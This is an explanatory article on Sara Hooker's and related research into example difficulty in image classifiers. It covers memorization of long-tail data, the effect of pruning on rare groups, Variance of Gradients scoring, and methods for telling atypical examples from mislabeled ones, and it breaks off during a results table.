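# Sara Hooker's research on example difficulty, long tails and training dynamics

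## Why average accuracy hides failures on rare examples

Sara Hooker is a machine-learning researcher. AI Engineer's 2026 conference biography, *Sara Hooker*, lists her as co-founder and chief executive of Adaption Labs, which builds AI systems meant to keep adapting without ever-larger training runs. She was previously a research scientist at Google Brain and vice president of research at the AI company Cohere. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes her as an advocate of cheaper systems that use less computing power.

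Between 2020 and 2022, Hooker co-wrote three papers on how to find unusual, mislabeled or hard examples in a dataset by tracking a model during training. All three were motivated by a weakness of average test accuracy, the usual measure of a model, which can hide failures on rare examples.

### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its training data consists of examples, each an image with its label. The scores depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which start out random. For each batch of examples, the training procedure computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is, and then the gradient, which here is how much the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and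 repeats this over many passes through the data. Engineers often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. They can compare checkpoints to follow the training dynamics of a single example, meaning how the model's output, error or gradients on that example change during training.

Researchers test a model on images it was not trained on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these images for which the model's highest-scoring class is correct. Three datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes. Each includes 10,000 test images. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with more than a million training images and another 50,000 for testing.

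Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 9,500 of a common kind and 500 of a rare kind. A model that gets every common image right and every rare one wrong scores 95%. So does a model that errs on 475 common images and 25 rare ones. Average accuracy doesn't show that, for people in the rare group, the first model is always wrong and the second is wrong only 5% of the time.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network to distinguish blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The network was 94.73% accurate overall but failed to recognize 62.65% of the blond men, compared with 19.09% of the blond women. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set and blond women 14%. Splitting the results by sex alone would not have exposed the problem, because the overall error rate was 2.37% for men and 7.15% for women.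 Few men in the dataset are blond, so "not blond" is nearly always the right answer for them.

### The long tail, and why models memorize it

Blond men are one small part of the long tail, which consists of the many kinds of example that are each rare in a dataset but together can make up a good share of it. The tail includes atypical examples, which are rare but valid, and noisy examples, which have a wrong label or a corrupted input. A model could learn the atypical examples if it had more like them, but more noisy examples would teach it nothing useful.

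Neural networks usually end up fitting both. They do this by memorization, which means fitting an example individually instead of through a pattern it shares with other examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a model must memorize to come close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. Textbook theory, by contrast, treats memorization as a fault, because a model that fits every mislabeled picture should do worse on new ones.

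In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, shown in foliage, in the sky or in close-up. A learning algorithm may have no way to predict well on a subpopulation until at least one example of it has appeared in the training data. Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once in a dataset of *n* examples. If it makes up around 1/*n* of all the data, fitting that example improves predictions on the whole subpopulation and raises overall accuracy by about 1/*n*. If the example is an outlier of a kind that will practically never recur, fitting it gains nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so to get the gains an algorithm must fit all such singletons, including the useless ones and any mislabeled ones whose given label is still the most likely guess.

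Feldman turned this into a lower bound. In the simplest version,

excess error ≥ τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where excess error is the gap to the best possible algorithm and τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the sample. For a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the examples are singletons. An algorithm that does not fit them comes out about 7 percentage points worse than the optimum, whose own error is about 15% with ten classes.

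The bound depends on the shape of the tail. If hardly any subpopulations have a frequency near 1/*n*, memorizing singletons has almost no benefit, even when the dataset is full of them. Memorizing a mislabeled example can do harm when the dataset has many correctly labeled examples of the same kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites support for the theory from image and language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Later theory has mostly built on Feldman's result. For example, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization also helps models combine rare features.

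A test of the theory needs a way to measure memorization. Feldman defined it as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(*i*) = Pr[model is right on *i* after training with *i*] − Pr[model is right on *i* after training without *i*].

If models get an image right 95% of the time when they trained on it and 10% of the time when they did not, its memorization value is 0.85. The C-score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is close to the second rate alone, since it measures how well models predict an example left out of their training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that the C-score is typically about one minus the memorization value, because models fit nearly everything they train on.

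Chance affects every training run, so measuring memorization directly would require retraining many times without each example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every image compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is small, but under the textbook view, removing memorized outliers should not have lowered accuracy at all.

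In a more telling experiment, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image noticeably raised accuracy on one test image of the same class. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy, as the theory predicts. Some of this effect is an artifact, since the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photos from the same session, but more than 80% of the influences they found were weaker than that.

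The images with the highest memorization scores include atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. A high score means that the rest of the data does not predict the label, but the cause could be either the image or the label.

### What a compressed model loses

If a network spends much of its capacity on rare examples, shrinking it should hurt those examples first. Engineers shrink networks to run them on phones and other small devices, either by pruning, which sets many of the weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Average accuracy drops only slightly. Hooker began studying this loss in 2019, when she, Courville and colleagues asked in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* whether it is spread evenly.

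Hooker and her colleagues trained 30 networks from random starting weights at each level of pruning, alongside 30 full networks, to limit the effect of chance differences between runs. For each test image, they compared the class most often chosen by the full networks with the class most often chosen by the pruned ones. If the two differed, they called the image a "pruning identified exemplar". Finding these images doesn't require correct labels, because the procedure only compares the networks' predictions with each other.

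Removing 90% of the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%, and the pruned and unpruned groups of networks disagreed on 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set. In 637 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. Some of these classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. On CIFAR-10, an easier task, only two of the ten classes were affected. Quantization did less damage, with its most aggressive form affecting 119 ImageNet classes.

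The flagged images were hard for the full networks too, which averaged 39.81% on them against 76.75% on the whole ImageNet test set. Some of that drop follows from the selection, since images on which networks disagree tend to lie near a boundary between classes. The human study is better evidence of what the images are like. Eighty-five people examined 1,230 images without knowing which ones the method had flagged:

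| Property of the image | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in view | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Class very close to another class | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blur, odd contrast or similar corruption | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Models therefore disagree on a mixture of fine distinctions, badly posed questions and labeling errors. Hooker and her co-authors concluded that some of the growth in network size may be an expensive way to handle problems that cleaning the data could address.

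The 2020 CelebA study asked who bears the loss when the images are of people. With 95% of the weights removed, accuracy slipped from 94.73% to 93.39%. The errors, which Hooker and colleagues averaged over ten models, changed as follows:

| Group | Error, full model | Error, pruned model | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% | 6.61% | 25% |
| Women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 25% |
| Men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24% |
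| Young people | 5.17% | 6.23% | 21% |
| Older people | 5.73% | 7.78% | 36% |
| Young men | 2.28% | 2.47% | 8% |
| Older men | 2.50% | 3.73% | 49% |

Splitting the results by sex alone shows no disparity, but older men lost the most in relative terms, and the rate at which the model wrongly called them blond doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%. The results depend heavily on the measure. In percentage points, older people as a whole lost more than older men did, and women lost more than men. The rate of missed blonds rose by 40% for women and only 8% for men, for whom it was already very high. The paper's general claim that compression amplifies existing bias against underrepresented groups therefore holds for some of its measures and not for others.

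*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that, with a different pruning procedure and extra fine-tuning, networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased, but that bias increases when more weights are removed.

### The case for auditing by ranking

The CelebA analysis was possible only because somebody had labeled every face as male or not and young or not. Hooker's argument for auditing, by which she means human inspection of a model or dataset for errors and unfair or unsafe behavior, starts from the rarity of such complete labels. In her 2021 Stanford lecture, *Model Deployment Beyond Test Set Accuracy*, she explained that auditors can measure the error for each subgroup and rebalance the training data only when they know which bias to look for and the labels are complete.

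Labels are usually missing, for reasons given in the lecture. Comprehensive labeling is very expensive at scale because a picture labeled "church" may also contain a bird, a nest, a street lamp and a statue. Collecting people's race or gender may be intrusive or run into legal obstacles. Other features can also act as proxies for a sensitive one, as an indoor background might for the species of a sleeping animal, and nobody can label every proxy. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) argued against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She argued that design choices such as compression add further harm, and that changing them can be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper on AI ethics, cites her article for the point that "data fixes" require knowing in advance which attributes matter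 and having reliable labels for them.

The compression papers name hiring, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and facial recognition as areas in which a small loss of average accuracy might conceal an intolerable loss for some people. People can't check every image in a large dataset but can check a few thousand, so Hooker proposes ranking the examples by difficulty and having people review the hardest first. The 2020 paper adapts the disagreement method for this purpose by measuring how far the vote counts shift, rather than only whether the majority vote changed. If 28 of 30 full models and 10 of 30 pruned ones call a face blond, the score is |28 − 10| + |2 − 20| = 36, and the auditor starts with the highest scores. Rare attributes were over-represented among the flagged faces even though the method had no access to attribute labels, so one ranking can be used to audit many attributes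 and their combinations.

The method needs dozens of trained models, and it is useless on training data that all of them fit perfectly, because they then never disagree. The lecture's other ranking tool, Variance of Gradients, doesn't need compressed models because it uses changes in an image's gradients over training.

The human study allows a rough estimate of how much work a ranking saves. A reviewer looking for bad labels would find them a little over twice as often among flagged ImageNet images as among the rest, so the ranking is useful for deciding which images to check first. But if those rates hold for the whole test set at 90% pruning, checking only the flagged tenth would miss about four in five of the badly labeled images.

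A deeper objection is that difficulty for the model doesn't measure harm to people. A hiring model trained on the decisions of a firm that consistently turned down qualified older applicants would learn that regular pattern early and apply it confidently, so the unjust rejections would be among the easiest examples in the dataset. Hooker's lecture raises a related worry with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was picking up tiny clues from the people around it. A classifier that recognizes cows by the pasture behind them is likewise right, at low loss, for a bad reason. The disagreement method also misses errors that the full and pruned models share, because an example scores zero when both make the same mistake on it, and the full CelebA model already missed most blond men.

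Hooker's lecture partly addresses this by recommending that reviewers see the least challenging examples as well as the most challenging. That helps if the reviewer can recognize a bad reason on sight. But easy examples usually make up most of a dataset, and a difficulty score doesn't indicate which of them are suspect. To find harms of that kind, an auditor still needs group labels for at least a sample, or test images in which the shortcut fails, such as cows on a beach.

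## Ranking examples by how much their gradients change

Variance of Gradients (VoG), unlike the comparison of full and pruned networks, needs only one model and a few checkpoints from its training run. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) proposed it in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, hypothesizing that an easy image's gradients settle early in training while a hard image's gradients keep changing. They contrast VoG with the C-score, which can require training up to 20,000 networks per dataset.

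### Computing the score

VoG uses input gradients rather than the loss gradients that drive training. An input gradient measures how much the model's score for one class changes when a pixel changes slightly. Researchers often display input gradients as a heat map, or saliency map, of the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Saliency maps usually describe a finished model, while VoG measures how much an image's map changed during training.

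The calculation starts at one checkpoint, with the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel. The class is the image's label or, if the image has no label, the model's own prediction. The score is the one before softmax, the last step of the network, which converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. Averaging over the three color channels leaves one gradient per pixel, *g*(*i*, *t*) for pixel *i* at checkpoint *t*. After repeating this at *K* checkpoints, Agarwal and colleagues compute each pixel's average gradient and its spread around that average:

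μ(*i*) = (1/*K*) × Σₜ *g*(*i*, *t*)

*v*(*i*) = √(1/*K*) × Σₜ [*g*(*i*, *t*) − μ(*i*)]²

The image's raw score is the average spread over its *N* pixels:

VoG = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *v*(*i*)

Finally, they subtract the average VoG of the image's class and divide by the standard deviation within that class.

The square root in the second formula is odd because it covers only 1/*K*, whereas a standard deviation would have the root over the whole expression and a variance would have none. As printed, the formula gives the variance multiplied by √*K*, which ranks images exactly as the variance would. But Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) built their version from Agarwal and colleagues' code, and they print the root over the whole expression in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, a benchmark of 13 difficulty scores. Agarwal and colleagues may therefore have computed the standard deviation.

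An example with two images, two pixels and three checkpoints shows that the difference can matter:

| | Gradients at pixel 1 | Gradients at pixel 2 | VoG as printed | VoG with standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 3, 6 | 5.20 | 1.22 |
| Image B | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 4.62 | 1.63 |

Pixel 1 of image A has a steady gradient, so its spread is zero, however large the gradient is. Pixel 2 averages 3 and deviates by −3, 0 and 3. The squares add up to 18, so its spread is √(1/3) × 18, or 10.39, and the average over the two pixels is 5.20. In image B, both pixels deviate by −2, 0 and 2, so each has a spread of √(1/3) × 8, or 4.62, and image A ranks as harder. With standard deviations the order flips, because A's pixels have spreads of 0 and 2.45, while both of B's have 1.63. Squaring gives extra weight to one large change over several moderate ones. Real images have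 at least a thousand pixels, so the two versions probably agree much more often than this example suggests.

If the average printed score in the class is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, the normalized scores are 1.20 for A and 0.62 for B. Normalizing compares each image only with others of its class, so a class that is hard throughout will not fill the top of the list. To find such classes, an auditor needs the raw scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that a class's average raw VoG correlates with its error rate, with a coefficient of 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100. Their code includes both versions of the score.

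### How the scores relate to errors

Agarwal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the CIFAR networks, they computed input gradients every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) for 350 epochs. For ImageNet, they saved 32 checkpoints. They then sorted the test images into ten equal groups by VoG.

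On all three datasets the error rate rose with VoG, and the top tenth had the highest error. The trend was stronger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on the easier CIFAR-10. Low-scoring images tend to show a centered object on a plain, often white background. High-scoring ones have cluttered backgrounds, unusual angles, extreme close-ups, partly hidden objects or heavy blur. On ImageNet the pattern also held when VoG was calculated for the predicted class instead of the true label, so an auditor could rank unlabeled images too. The plots don't compare VoG with simpler signals such as the model's confidence, so they don't show whether VoG finds errors any better.

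Images with high VoG scores had higher error when the scores were computed from checkpoints in the last three epochs of training, but lower error when they were computed from the first three. Hooker and her coauthors attribute this to the network learning easy images before hard ones, so that the gradients of the easy images change most at the start. On ImageNet, the network's accuracy was 51.87% at the early stage and 76.68% at the late one.

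The timing of the reversal varies. On the CIFAR datasets it appeared only when Agarwal and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, for the early stage. They also tested VoG on a toy problem with two clusters of points, where the hardest points are those closest to the class boundary. In the example provided with their code, those points already have the highest scores in the first five of 15 epochs. Late checkpoints are therefore safer for an auditor, and Agarwal and colleagues report that the last three are enough for a robust ranking.

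They also suggest that early scores can reveal a network's reliance on a shortcut. Among the apple images in CIFAR-100, those with the lowest early scores were disproportionately red, which they interpret as a color bias early in training. This is somewhat at odds with the reversal, under which a low early score should mark a hard image.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution example differs in kind from the model's training data. Agarwal and colleagues first tested VoG as a detector of such examples on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 types of corruption. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution image above a random normal one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

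VoG averaged 85.42%, better than seven of the nine existing methods. The two that beat it were an autoencoder, at 89.89%, and a more elaborate variant called AEGAN, at 95.93%. Both require training an additional network, and Hooker and her coauthors argue that neither scales to datasets like ImageNet. VoG's scores also varied less across types of corruption than those of any other method except AEGAN.

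Further tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10 compared VoG's ability to detect unfamiliar images with that of a common baseline, the probability that the model gives its top class. Across three network designs and five sets of unfamiliar images, VoG's AUROC was 2.62 percentage points higher on average. It was about 6 points higher for WideResNet and 3 for ResNet-18, but more than a point lower for DenseNet. With both ResNet-18 and DenseNet, VoG did 7.6 points worse than the baseline at recognizing pure random noise.

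ImageNet-O is a harder test and closer to an auditor's problem. Its images belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its makers chose them because classifiers confidently mislabel them. Agarwal and colleagues found 30% of these images in the top quarter of VoG scores and 24% in the bottom quarter. A random ranking would put 25% in each, so an auditor would find only 1.2 times as many by checking the top quarter as by checking a random one.

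The definition of one of their other metrics makes it unclear whether out-of-distribution images get high or low VoG scores. To treat these images as the group to detect, they multiply the scores by −1, which makes sense only if the images score low. This wording may be carried over from the confidence baseline, where unfamiliar images do score low. If they did multiply the VoG scores by −1, the unfamiliar images in those tests would be at the bottom of an auditor's list.

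### Detecting wrong labels

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether VoG picks out examples that a network can fit only by memorization. They randomly shuffled the labels of 20% of the training images and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set, wrong labels included. The shuffled images had higher scores on average:

| Dataset | Labels | Images | Mean VoG | Standard deviation |
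|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unchanged | 40,000 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shuffled | 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unchanged | 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shuffled | 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

For both datasets, a t-test gave a p-value below 0.001, from which the authors conclude that VoG distinguishes memorized examples from the rest. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups really had the same average. It depends heavily on the number of images. On CIFAR-10, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages, is

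√(0.54²/40,000 + 0.75²/10,000) ≈ 0.008.

The observed gap of 0.23 is about 29 times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But with this many images, a gap of only 0.03 would also have given a p-value below 0.001.

An auditor has to judge single images, so the spread within each group matters more than the gap between the averages. On CIFAR-10 that gap is less than half of either group's standard deviation, so the groups overlap heavily. If the scores followed bell curves with these averages and spreads, a random image with a shuffled label would outscore a random unchanged one about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100. The real scores are probably skewed, but assuming lognormal curves instead raises these figures only to 61% and 65%. Part of the overlap on CIFAR-10 arises because about one in ten shuffled labels would still be right by chance.

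If the scores follow bell curves, an auditor who checked every CIFAR-10 image scoring above 0.85 would check about 18,400 images and find half of the shuffled ones. About 27% of the checked images would have shuffled labels, compared with 20% in a random selection. The share would be higher among the images with the very highest scores, because the scores of shuffled images are more spread out. VoG can move wrong labels up a list, but a high score is weak evidence that any particular label is wrong.

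### Whether the ranking is stable

A ranking is of limited use to an auditor if retraining the same network would change it. Agarwal and colleagues present stability as a strength of VoG. They trained five CIFAR-10 networks from different random weights and found a similar error rate at each level of VoG in all five. This shows that high-scoring images are hard as a group in every run, but the group could contain different images each time.

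They also measured how much each image's score varied between networks. The average standard deviation was 3.81 × 10⁻⁹ across 10 CIFAR-10 networks and 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-100. Across five CIFAR-10 networks trained with different batch sizes (the number of images per training step), it was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Agarwal and colleagues do not give the scale of the scores, so these figures cannot show whether the order of the images is stable. If most scores lay between zero and 10⁻⁸, a deviation of 3.81 × 10⁻⁹ would reorder much of the list. The scores can't be on the same scale as in the shuffled-label test, where they averaged between 0.5 and 0.9, because separately trained networks would then have to agree more closely than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

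A more direct test is to repeat the training and count how many places each image moves in the ranking. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed VoG and seven other difficulty scores for each. They averaged each score over five runs and compared the ranking with one from five other runs. Depending on the score and the sample of runs, the median image moved by 3–10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. When they split the dataset into an easy half and a hard half, 5–20% of the images switched halves. VoG's main attraction is that it can rank images from a single run, but such a ranking would be noisier still. For most scores, the hard images, which an auditor wants to find, also varied more between runs than the easy ones.

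Kwok and colleagues then added two scores that other researchers had already computed and looked for what all the scores have in common. A single component, in effect a shared scale of difficulty, explained about 85% of the variation, with nearly equal weight on every score. Four scores, including VoG, each also had a distinct component, and those four components together explained about 10%. Most of what VoG measures therefore also appears in simpler scores, such as an image's average loss over training, which requires no input gradients. Kwok and colleagues argue that this weakens claims that particular scores, including VoG, are especially good substitutes for scores that take more computation.

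They also found that many images change in difficulty from one network design to another. For most of the scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to distinguish two families of networks. This matters for anyone using the ready-made VoG scores that Agarwal and colleagues offer for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because those scores reflect how one kind of network learned each dataset.

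H-CAT, a benchmark by Seedat and colleagues, covers more kinds of difficulty. They planted eight kinds of hard example, including wrong labels, corrupted or unrelated images, and atypical views, mainly in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured how well each of the 13 methods found them, across more than 14,000 combinations of method, dataset, network and other settings. Scores that track the model's confidence during training were the best general-purpose choice. Scores based on the model's outputs, or on an image's distance from typical members of its class, ranked examples most consistently between runs. Gradient-based scores such as VoG are in neither group.

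VoG's average rank varied widely, where 1 is best. It was 4.75 for labels swapped with a neighboring class, such as a 3 labeled as a 2 or a 4, 10 for zoomed-in images, and 12.5, close to last, for images with altered texture. The result for zoomed-in images is surprising because Agarwal and colleagues found extreme close-ups among the images at the top of their VoG rankings.

Two features of the benchmark may explain some of the difference. Seedat and colleagues trained their networks for only 10 or 20 epochs, so their VoG scores may include more of the early stage, when the ranking can be reversed. The ranks also depend on the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to putting hard examples at the very top of the list. On one type of mislabeling, switching to AUROC moves VoG from fifth or sixth place to seventh or eighth, and average loss from twelfth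 or thirteenth to fourth or fifth. The exact order of the methods is therefore less reliable than the broad result that no score is good at finding everything.

How much instability matters depends on the use. *Human not in the loop* (2023) describes using VoG to order elbow X-rays from easy to hard when training a model to classify fractures, so that medical experts don't have to rate the images. A rough order may be enough for that, because the exact place of one X-ray matters little. Someone who deletes or relabels every image above a cutoff needs much more precision, since another training run could move many images across it. The usual remedy is to average over several runs. Kwok and colleagues found that this almost always made difficulty scores agree more closely, but that gradient-based scores were an exception. Each additional run also reduces VoG's computational advantage.

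## Telling rare examples from mislabeled ones

Even a perfectly stable difficulty ranking would mix examples that need opposite treatment. A photo of a horse from an odd angle is atypical, and the remedy is to collect more images like it or give it more weight in training. A photo of a horse labeled "donkey" needs to be relabeled or removed. Deleting every hard example would lose the rare groups that an auditor wants to protect, and giving them all extra weight would train the model on errors.

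Researchers often describe the difference in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data itself. In this scheme, a model's uncertainty is mainly epistemic for atypical examples and mainly aleatoric for noisy ones.

### The cost of favoring hard examples

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, a paper Hooker co-wrote, measured what happens when a training method doesn't make this distinction. They tested methods that save time by training mostly on high-loss examples. One of these, Selective Backprop, compares each image's loss with recent losses and trains on the image with probability

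P = (share of recent losses that are lower)^β.

With β = 2, an image with a higher loss than 90% of recent images has a 0.9² = 81% chance of selection, and the median image has a 25% chance. Overall, the method trains on about a third of the images. The test errors on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training data | Standard training | Selective Backprop, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.28% | 4.39% |
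| 25% of labels random | 8.53% | 12.28% |
| 50% of labels random | 13.27% | 33.73% |
| 50% of images replaced by random pixels | 6.72% | 17.92% |

On clean data, the method reached a target error with a third of the usual computation for weight updates and almost no loss of accuracy. On corrupted data, it selected the corrupted images more often than the clean ones. A second method, which uses prioritized sampling only when it predicts a benefit, did little damage but saved almost no time.

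As a partial fix, Hu and colleagues replaced the loss with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to "horse" for a picture labeled "donkey", the loss is high but the entropy is low, so the picture loses its priority. With half the labels random, this version halved the computation needed to reach the target error. With random pixels, it did slightly worse than the loss-based version.

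*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) shows, using pictures of skin lesions, that entropy also can't reliably separate mislabeled images from hard but correctly labeled ones. Agreement between the model's predictions and the labels was more informative. The predictions usually matched the labels of easy images throughout training, matched those of hard images some of the time, and persistently differed from wrong labels.

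### Giving the model more data

In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) reasoned that if more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, it should help a model learn atypical examples but not noisy ones. To test this, they used data augmentation as an easy substitute for new data, randomly flipping and cropping the training images.

To know the right answers in advance, D'souza, Hooker and their coauthors built datasets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that were 60% typical, 20% atypical and 20% noisy, with shuffled labels for the noisy images. They made two versions of each:

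- In the frequency version, the atypical images are a random selection that appears once, while each typical image appears twice.
- In the C-score version, the atypical images are the 20% with the lowest C-scores, the hardest to predict when left out of training.

They trained networks for 60 epochs and ranked the images by the probability the network gave to each image's label. They trained one network without augmentation and another with standard augmentation of every image. For targeted augmentation, they augmented every image in the first three epochs and then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities in each later epoch.

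Without augmentation, the atypical and noisy groups overlapped heavily, and by the end of training the ranking could not tell them apart. With standard augmentation, the atypical images rose in the ranking while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom, although the noisy ones began to rise late in training as the network memorized them. Targeted augmentation kept the groups apart throughout. Test accuracy was as follows:

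| Dataset version | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | None | 60.7% | 36.7% |
| Frequency | Standard | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Frequency | Targeted | 83.1% | 48.8% |
| C-score | None | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| C-score | Standard | 77.0% | 60.4% |
| C-score | Targeted | 85.4% | 56.4% |

On the original, unmodified datasets, accuracy was 93.11% for CIFAR-10 and 77.46% for CIFAR-100.

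Targeted augmentation beat standard augmentation by 8 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 but lost by 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-100. The reason is unclear. The datasets have different numbers of classes, but D'souza and colleagues also used different training schedules, lowering the learning rate at epochs 10, 20 and 30 on CIFAR-10 and at epochs 40, 50 and 55 on CIFAR-100. The table also doesn't show the spread across repeated runs.

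They attribute the better separation to targeted augmentation giving the network more chances to learn atypical images and seeming to hinder memorization of mislabeled ones. The first effect is doubtful. Mislabeled images make up 20% of the data, and the method augments the lowest-ranked 20%, so the better the separation, the more of the augmentation goes to mislabeled images and the less to atypical ones. Hindering memorization is therefore the more likely explanation, but it can't fully account for the gain over standard augmentation, which also alters the mislabeled images.

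The evidence for separation consists of plots of the rankings, with no detection rate, so an auditor can't tell how many atypical images they would lose by deleting everything below a given cutoff. The atypical groups are also imperfect stand-ins for a long tail. In the frequency version they are ordinary photos, with thousands of similar ones elsewhere in the dataset. In the C-score version they probably include some of CIFAR's own labeling errors, since a wrong label also gives an image a low C-score. Flips and crops add little new information, because a model can learn almost nothing about other blond men from a mirrored photo of one.

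The noise is also artificial, because shuffling labels spreads errors evenly, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous images. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes random slips from errors on examples that people find hard to classify, and suggests that the second kind is harder to fix. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates more realistic test cases by degrading images step by step, such as by filling the gaps in a handwritten digit until it most resembles a different digit. Such images can be both unusual and mislabeled, so sorting them into either rare or mislabeled may not work.

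### Doubts about the two kinds of uncertainty

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) also question whether the epistemic–aleatoric division is sound, showing in *Position* that common definitions contradict each other. Suppose a model has ruled out every possibility except that a coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of remaining possibilities, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. The paper also cites tests in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the two estimates ranked examples too similarly to separate rare ones from mislabeled ones.

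In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the standard mathematical measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its definition as the uncertainty that more training data removes. The proof uses a case in which all the training data come from one setting and the question concerns another. A hospital would face a similar problem if it had records only for adults and wanted to know how a drug affects children. If the adult records carry no information about this, more of them won't help, but a few children's records might settle it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

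This criticism applies to both groups that D'souza and colleagues wanted to separate. A second annotator can correct a wrong label. Adding correctly labeled pictures of horses would also make a model more certain that the picture labeled "donkey" shows a horse, so its uncertainty about the picture would fall while its loss on the label stayed high. For atypical examples, more data helps only if it includes similar examples. If these make up one in 10,000 images from the usual source, another 1,000 images will probably include none. An auditor can still ask which remedy an example needs without settling what to call the uncertainty.

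### Which examples a network forgets

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) separate rare examples from mislabeled ones by how quickly a network forgets them. They divide the training data into two random halves and train on the first until the network predicts every given label, including the wrong ones. They then train on the second half alone and record when the network permanently stops predicting each first-half example's given label. The network forgets a mislabeled horse quickly, because the second half contains many correctly labeled horses. It takes longer to forget a rare example, because little in the second half contradicts that example's label.

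Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels to a random wrong class and measured the AUROC of several signals for detecting these images, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| How late the network learns the example | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy on the example over the first training | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in its label over the first training | 0.947 | 0.860 |
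| How soon the network forgets the example | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

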